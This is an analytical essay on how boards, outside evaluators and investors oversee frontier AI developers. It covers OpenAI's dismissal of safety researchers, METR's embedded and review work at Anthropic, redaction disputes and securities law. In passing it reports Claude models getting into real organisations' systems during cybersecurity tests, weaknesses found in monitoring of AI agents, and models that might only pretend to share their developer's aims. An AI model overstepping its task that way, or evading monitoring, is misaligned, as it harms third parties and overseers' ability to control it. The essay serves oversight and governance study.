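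OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" and had slowed some development to strengthen security. The *Times* had seen the emails, and its report does not quote him disputing them.

The report does not establish whether the board heard about the warning, and it doesn't name the executives who received the emails. Altman is both a director and chief executive, but employees said he was not closely involved in security and that Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions. Even if Altman knew about the warning, the outside directors may not have.

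It is easy to judge the executives too harshly, because staff at a big AI company probably send many worried emails and reporters look for the ones whose warnings came true. Still, this warning was about the right safeguard, since OpenAI's own simulation later suggested that better monitoring could have raised the alarm in time.

The employees seem to have roughly followed OpenAI's recommendation to raise safety concerns through normal business channels first. The company also expects managers to escalate concerns promptly, but an executive who thinks the decision is his has no obvious reason to escalate a concern about it. A board could close this gap by requiring any executive who rejects a written safety concern about a test or release to send the concern and his answer to the board's safety committee within the week. OpenAI's committee could then have insisted on monitoring before the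 tests continued.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with another outside group, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. The three say they had warned colleagues about new model designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

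OpenAI dismissed the researchers after searching for the source of a leak. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, reports that the company suspected them of passing on details of its models' internal design. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the search began after a September article about the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model.

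OpenAI says the three fired employees violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they have described. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that each had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

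The researchers deny the leak and say that nobody gave them a written explanation. Korbak says the only reason he heard was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She replies that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that she told the executive at once when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

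The three then wrote a letter urging OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and clarify how staff may work with outside safety groups. The letter very probably went to directors as well as managers, though news reports describe its recipients differently. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* lists board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. The *Wall Street Journal*, which reviewed the letter, also says it was addressed to board members and safety committees, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. NPR says it went to OpenAI's "safety leadership", and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) mentions only the Safety and Security Committee,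 but both descriptions are compatible with the longer list.

It also seems to have arrived before it was public. The researchers posted it on October 8, but a research leader had told staff on October 7 that the company strongly agreed with its recommendations. That reply came from management, and the news reports do not mention one from the board.

Some directors had probably heard the underlying concern before the dismissals. According to the letter, the researchers' outside contacts took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*), and directors supported Balesni's work on monitoring. This is the researchers' account, and it doesn't establish that the whole board discussed the matter, that any director approved a particular message, or that the directors knew the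 dismissals were coming.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping personnel evidence private, and it had tolerated blunt criticism until then. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. But when a company doesn't put its reasons in writing, they are hard to answer, and the remaining employees may conclude that talking to outsiders is dangerous, whoever is right. Wang said she feared that employees would be too afraid to be frank with auditors.

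SB 53 might not settle the question either. The law does not protect disclosures to METR, although it could protect the researchers' warnings to their own superiors if those warnings were about a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI has had a similar dispute before. In April 2024, it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which he denied. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says the company told him he was being fired rather than warned because of a security memo. He had shared the memo with the board. If his account is right, telling directors made his position worse.

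*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, at the end of October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. The directors could do more than Congress in a case like this because they can see the evidence. A board could require a lawyer who reports to the directors to review the file before the company dismisses anyone who has raised a safety concern in the past year. The lawyer would check whether the company had punished other staff in the same way for similar breaches, and whether the employee had received the accusation in writing and had a chance to answer it. If someone is stealing secrets, the company can cut off their access the same day and finish the review afterwards.

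### Secrets, false alarms and managers' authority

Directors already have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so telling one of them is much safer than telling a journalist or a friend at another laboratory. That should ease managers' worry that a direct route will spread secrets. A model's design can be worth billions to a rival, and a company can't let each employee decide who should know it. Staff who trust a secure channel that keeps a proper record also have less reason to use disappearing messages, as Sutskever did when he sent directors his and Murati's evidence in 2023.

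Most reports will be minor or mistaken. Suppose staff send 100 a year, 5 of them serious, and someone spends three hours on each. The company then spends 60 hours for every serious problem it finds, which is worthwhile if even one of those problems resembles the missing monitoring at OpenAI. Someone other than the directors should do this work. The head of internal audit, for example, could sort the reports and send the directors the urgent ones immediately, along with a one-line entry for each of the rest. People who report in good faith but are wrong need the same protection as those who are right, since nobody can know in advance which they will be.

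The harm to managers' authority is harder to avoid. If engineers can appeal to a director whenever they lose an argument, managers will spend their time defending decisions. They may also stop writing down their doubts or, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, put less effort into their proposals. A board can reduce the damage by asking staff to try their manager first, unless the matter is urgent or concerns that manager. The director who receives a report should not give orders to the team. He should find out whether the person who made the decision knew what the engineer knew, which is much the same test that OpenAI's compliance team uses. He should take the matter to the committee only if that person did not know, or if the danger is serious enough for the directors to decide for themselves.

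## Bringing in outside evaluators: access, independence and the right to publish

An outside evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety practices. The developer can reassign or dismiss its own employees, including an engineer who writes to a director or an auditor who samples logs. An outside evaluator's staff keep their jobs if they find a problem, although the developer might not invite them back. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the developer, with nearly the same access as an employee.

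Preparing material for an outside evaluator can lead a developer to find a problem before the evaluator has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts, which the company identified in August while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

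Outside evaluators can also find weaknesses in a developer's safeguards. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October one person from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring and also found weaknesses. Outsiders can also compare companies, which no internal auditor can do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger from AI agents working inside the companies.

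But all of this work needed the developer's permission. The value of an outside check depends on who selects the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator may see and publish, and whether the board sees the findings before management edits them.

### Who picks the evaluator, and who pays

Developers currently choose their own evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists what Anthropic says it looks for in them. Evaluators need enough expertise to understand how a test can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They should not own any part of Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. They also need access that extends to training and safeguards, and the freedom to publish.

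Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator fits the independence requirement badly. In September 2026 it named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

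Accounting firms have had the same problem. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. Since 2002 American law has barred audit firms from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, and has made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. Companies still pay their auditors, so it may be tolerable for Anthropic to pay Faculty if the board's safety and risk committee appoints the firm and only that committee can dismiss it. The joint business group is harder to justify, because an Accenture partner who sells Claude to clients has an obvious reason to dislike a damning report. Accenture could at least tell the committee how much the group earns.

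METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can withstand losing a developer's goodwill better than most evaluators can. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR does accept access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using them. The access matters more than the tokens, because an evaluator of frontier models can hardly work without access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

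METR and Redwood acknowledged this pressure after investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. They stood by their findings. A board can reduce the pressure by guaranteeing evaluators access for two or three years, so that they know they will keep it even if they publish unwelcome findings.

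### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design), CNA reports. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction goes too far, without revealing the redacted material.

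Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication | Evaluator named for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the text | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | The evaluator; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object publicly | – |
| Third | Much of what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier | METR |

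SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Starting a new evaluator on limited terms is reasonable, since neither side knows how the other works. But until Anthropic expands those rights, a favourable review from SecureBio deserves less weight than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

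Two of the exclusions from METR's access matter little, because customer data and lawyers' letters seldom show whether a model is dangerous. The exclusion of architecture matters more. A new design could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, as the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had warned, and an evaluator who isn't allowed to see the design could miss the change. Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for its rivals, but says it will generally try to share architecture when the stakes justify it, after an internal approval. METR's embedded staff could ask Anthropic for a narrower promise to tell them whenever a new design reduces what monitors can read, even if it doesn't explain the design.

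Anthropic also requires the six to keep their work from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets, but the six can't easily ask those colleagues whether a strange result looks familiar.

### The dispute over who may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But as late as October 5, both companies were privately asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic had apparently softened its position by October 8, and a week later it announced the METR arrangement.

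Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause works much like a veto if nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company counts as confidential.

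Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The companies discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams, and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observers would make it very hard for staff to speak frankly. Barring evaluators from working at two developers at once would shrink an already small supply, since few organisations can do this work and one of them, METR, has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Walling off a team, as METR has done at Anthropic, seems a better compromise.

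Evaluators have published terms of their own. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the open letter, which asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On October 14, METR proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood, worked through visits. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. OpenAI thinks developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing starts. That suits a planned test of a new model, but investigators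 need a right to ask for more time and data. Had this inquiry kept strictly to its original scope, it would have ended after two days with an incomplete record.

An evaluator's right to announce a redaction is useful because it lets outsiders know that important evidence exists. They still don't know whether the missing passage was alarming, but they and the company's directors can ask the company about it.

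### METR's October review: low risk, mostly because the models were limited

The August risk report described Anthropic's models as of July 15, 2026, including Model 2, an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that these models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that conclusion for METR on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

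The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the evaluators think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

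METR did this review under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. The review is blunt, which shows that an evaluator can sometimes publish strong criticism even when the developer holds a veto. But the newer terms are still an improvement, because readers cannot tell from one published criticism how many others a veto has stopped or an evaluator never wrote down.

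The reason for the low rating matters more to a director than the rating itself, because a model's limited ability offers no protection once a more capable model arrives. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training two more internal models, codenamed Model 3 and Model 4, between August and October. METR's agreement about the July models does not cover them.

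### Measuring how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR published a bigger study on November 5. From August 12 to October 29, its staff examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own AI research, because a large speed-up could produce dangerous abilities before anyone is prepared for them. The study was separate from the embedded team's work and had different terms.

METR saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trains its models, training compute, headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, although the agreed scope excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about the question met METR's team often and did some of the analysis. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating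 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's text on these details ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Taking its other evidence into account, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

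Access to unreleased models affected the result. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The system card for Haiku 5.5, a public Anthropic model, gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

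METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use but stressed that this share was very uncertain. Staff mostly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to a staff survey that supported a reassuring conclusion in Anthropic's February risk report, so its doubts about surveys don't seem to depend on whether the results are reassuring.

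It found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and it was not confident in the latest one. The index could also exaggerate the speed-up, because it measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Members of METR's team disagreed about parts of the evidence. According to thezvi, though, they had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found what they were looking for.

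### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and state that they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions matched his own.

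His argument is sound when applied to the public, because a detailed account of why research at a leading AI company has doubled in pace would be extremely useful to its rivals, including careless ones. But it doesn't justify withholding anything from Anthropic's directors, who already have a duty to keep the company's secrets. They should get all 100 pages directly from METR, without a summary from management, and meet METR's team with no executives present. They could ask which redacted finding worried the team most. The trustees should be able to read the report on the same terms. For everyone else, thezvi passes on a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

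The table compares the terms of four pieces of METR's work.

| Work | What METR could see | What the developer could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, Anthropic | The internal risk report | Anything, or the whole review; it removed nothing |
| Acceleration study, Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anything not public; it removed most of the best evidence |
| Embedded team, Anthropic | Much of what risk staff see | Narrow categories fixed in advance |
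| Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI | Transcripts, over six days on site | Information not already public |

Anthropic's redactions were heaviest where METR had seen the most. The embedded team was an exception, but its terms had not yet been tested by a finding as sensitive as those in the acceleration study. Directors should watch how Anthropic interprets "narrow" when the team first produces such a finding.

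### When Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects such an acceleration. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes an update to this threshold. In it, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was yet going twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less sure of this because its models were doing so well on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

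METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day as the acceleration study. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the August report had understated the acceleration and that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of her colleagues' report, went further and said the models seemed to have crossed it.

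METR's figures do not settle the matter. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Then AI alone has raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times the old one, which is just short of double. With METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3, the same sum gives 1.24 and 2.6. The estimate is also for October, and the August report described July. So Anthropic's statement in August could have been correct, but it had little margin for error, and the company was already losing confidence in the tests behind it.

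On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic and METR's Cotra therefore agree that the company has met the threshold, but not on whether its current models were enough to meet it. Anthropic's explanation is consistent with the calculation above, and it also spares the company from admitting that the August report was wrong.

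Directors need to know how long a safety assessment stays valid. At 1.9 times the pace of progress before October 2025, the six months that Anthropic allows between risk reports contain as much progress as over 11 months did before. A board that was comfortable with a six-month interval in 2024 would now need a report roughly every three months to be equally up to date.

Investors learned of the change nine days before the shares began trading. McCandlish says Anthropic had started the process with METR earlier in the year, expecting progress to accelerate. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting scrutiny of the subject then, and for giving METR data that contradicted the more reassuring reading of Anthropic's own report.

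### Do embedded evaluators resemble bank examiners?

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners work on site, where they can notice reckless behaviour before it hurts the public.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag, says "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He thinks six people would spend most of their time keeping up with reading and would miss whatever they had no time to examine.

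Six is not a small number for a company of Anthropic's size, though. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or one embedded evaluator for every 880. In 2012 JPMorgan had about 65 resident examiners from its main federal regulator and some 260,000 employees, or one for every 4,000. Krell's point about reading is stronger, because AI agents produce far more material than people do. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins, software flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Six people reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year each would have needed nearly 13 years. Embedded evaluators therefore have to sample or use an AI reader, which they first need to test on planted examples. They can still do a lot on a narrow question, as the single METR employee who spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring did.

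The larger difference is legal power. Bank examiners can demand documents, and their agency can fine a bank or order it to stop. METR works at Anthropic by agreement and has none of these powers. Even with legal power, examiners can miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on a portfolio of derivatives, and a Senate subcommittee later found that the bank had left the portfolio's results out of regular reports to the regulator that had examiners on site. Those 65 examiners did not stop the loss, partly because they relied on lists and reports that the bank prepared. Embedded evaluators, like internal auditors, should take their list of models and agents from computing records.

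Bank examiners also keep their reports confidential, but they can still be effective because their agency can act on the findings. An evaluator with no power to act has to rely on publicity, or on directors who will act for it. Redacting its report therefore weakens the evaluator far more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner.

### Who can insist on an outside review

Anthropic's policy leaves most outside reviews to the company's discretion. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, notes that the February 2026 version promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review of risk reports. The policy made such a review compulsory in certain circumstances, but Anthropic said then that its models did not yet require one. Since the company has since declared that it met the acceleration threshold, the board should ask it to state in writing whether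 outside review is now compulsory, for which reports, and from what date.

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust can refuse to approve a risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals until an outsider has checked the comparisons. For other reports, they can ask for information and press their elected directors to commission a review. Trustees with no technical staff would probably learn more from an hour each quarter with METR's embedded team than from another briefing by management.

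The federal government has so far relied on promises. In late September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which lists independent evaluation among four safety measures. Trump has called it "morally binding". The accord does not specify how the evaluations should work, so a company could honour it by hiring an evaluator on terms that METR would reject. It may still help a director, who can remind a reluctant chief executive that he has publicly agreed to independent evaluation.

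Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year. It was signed in July 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028. These developers will then no longer be able to avoid an outside check by declining to invite one. But 2028 is a long wait, since Anthropic released or trained several major models in 2026 alone, and Congress could replace the law before the first audit if it passes the FRONTIER Act. Yearly audits would also suit procedures better than models, for the same reason that yearly internal audits do.

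*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to describe how much an audit can prove. The lowest comes from a time-limited audit, and the highest from continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A scale like this would help directors interpret a clean report, because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a week of reading documents to a year inside the company with access to its logs.

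A board that wants better terms than the law requires can set them itself before 2028. Its safety committee could choose the evaluator, sign the contract, and receive every full report when management does. If management wanted to redact the public version, it would have to give the committee a reason for each passage it removed, and the evaluator could respond. This would take the committee a few hours per report, and the directors would at least know what had been withheld from the public.

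## What investors can find out, and what the law demands of directors

Most investors, unlike directors, have no duty to keep a company's secrets, so they get only the information that management promised them in a contract or that the law requires the company to publish.

### Bargaining for information at a private company

A private company publishes little, so investors have to negotiate for information when they invest. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), investors in the usual venture-backed start-up take board seats and preferred shares, which often let them veto certain big decisions. Investors too small for a seat may get a contractual right to regular accounts, a budget and sometimes a visit, none of which would normally reveal a failed safety test.

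An investor can also ask to send a board observer, who reads the directors' papers and listens to their discussions but has no vote. The company can usually ask observers to leave when the board takes legal advice or discusses something in which the investor has a conflict of interest. Observers also don't learn anything that management has kept from the board. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

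Before a funding round closes, a large investor could ask for more information, such as notice within five working days if a model escapes its test environment and a copy of every outside evaluator's report. But a developer with many willing investors can easily refuse.

This special access usually ends when the company lists its shares. Since 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has barred listed companies from giving important information to selected investors unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. Investors who agree generally can't trade the company's shares until the information is public. A fund that was close to a private developer may therefore learn less after the listing, even though everyone else learns much more.

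### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus has about 94 pages on risks. The company warns that its models may take harmful actions and that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than it can insure against (International Business Times, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). It also admits that it may discover a model's new abilities only after releasing the model (The New Republic, *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026). The prospectus lists Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk too (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

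Buyers could also learn who elects the directors and what the trust may do, but they learned less about how well these arrangements work. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the company gives no assurance that its efforts to reduce the risks will succeed. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. A buyer who wanted to know how far to trust Anthropic's safety assessments would have learned more from METR's October review.

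The prospectus also changed during the sale. The first public version had blanks where buyers expected third-quarter figures. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment in early November filled them in, with revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and commitments of $895.4 billion, and added text on AI safety. A later amendment added the statement that Anthropic had met its acceleration threshold. An investor can compare the versions by computer and read only the changes, which show what the company, its lawyers or the SEC's staff thought buyers still needed to know. The staff's review is no guarantee, and the cover states that the SEC has not judged the prospectus's accuracy.

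American law requires a prospectus to include what is "material", meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh its probability against its size. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident that would destroy a company worth $1.5 trillion. The expected loss is

0.001 × $1.5 trillion = $1.5 billion,

which any shareholder would want to know about. If the same incident would hurt thousands of strangers but cost the company only $10 million, the expected loss is $10,000, and the company could argue that it need not mention it. A prospectus is therefore a better guide to what AI might cost shareholders than to what it might cost everyone else.

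### When a company can be liable for what it says

People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus was misleading on a material point, without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. Directors who signed it can defend themselves by showing that they investigated and reasonably believed it was accurate. This gives each director a personal reason to check any safety claims in it before signing. Buyers can recover only the part of their loss that falls below the offering price.

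After the listing, investors who sue over an annual or interim report usually have to prove that the company lied or was reckless. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, although a half-truth can. A developer that publishes its good test results and omits the bad ones therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that publishes none. That may discourage selective reporting, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend publishing no results.

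Even a warning can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Alphabet told investors that security failures could harm it, but did not say that it had found a flaw exposing the data of Google+ users. A federal appeals court let the shareholders' suit go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic seems to have avoided this mistake. It cited its own recent cybersecurity incidents when discussing what autonomous AI could do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

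Investors may still hear about the next incident from the victim rather than the developer. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and data. It probably doesn't apply if a developer's agent breaks into somebody else's network and leaves the developer's own network unharmed.

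### Asking for a vote

Shareholders who want to know more can propose a vote at the annual meeting, for example on whether the company should publish a report about a danger. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, someone who has held $25,000 of stock for a year, or $2,000 for three years, can usually make the company include the proposal in the voting materials it sends to all shareholders. The result seldom binds the company, but *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) notes that companies can feel pressure to respond.

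Directors feel much less pressure if the founders hold most of the votes. In *A flawed system and one man's hubris cost Meta shareholders $17 billion*, Behar (2026) describes a 2021 proposal on harmful content that his activist group, As You Sow, made at Meta. It won 63.1% of the independent shareholders' vote but only 19% of the total. Zuckerberg's votes defeated the proposal, and the founders' special share would have the same effect at Anthropic.

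Shareholders may soon find it harder to call a vote. In September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026). National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026) reports the SEC's argument that Congress never gave it power over this subject, which belongs to state law and company charters. Shareholders without another right to use the company's materials would have to prepare and send their own. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that the company could also use the proxies it receives to vote on their proposal, unless individual shareholders ticked a box to prevent this. Rockefeller had a similar problem with the company's proxy machinery in 1929, but he had the money to run his own campaign.

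Someone who bought Anthropic shares when they were first listed could not use the shareholder proposal rule until November 2027, and it may be gone by then. A proposal that is certain to lose can still be useful, because directors who have received its warning will find it harder to say later that nobody told them.

### What directors may take on trust

Most of the leading developers are incorporated in Delaware, where the law does not require directors to check everything themselves. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on outside experts if the company chose them with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the experts' competence.

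This protection does not cover a director who knows that a report is wrong, because the director cannot then rely on it in good faith. The statute refers to people, so if an AI model wrote the safety assessment, the director is presumably relying on the officer who presented it. That reliance is easier to defend if the officer checked the model's work.

Directors also have a duty of oversight, which Delaware's courts developed over almost three decades. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. In 1996 the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit and said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system exists. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if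 they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring a red flag. In both cases, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. The directors in *Stone* won because their bank had a reasonable system, even though employees had failed to report suspicious transactions.

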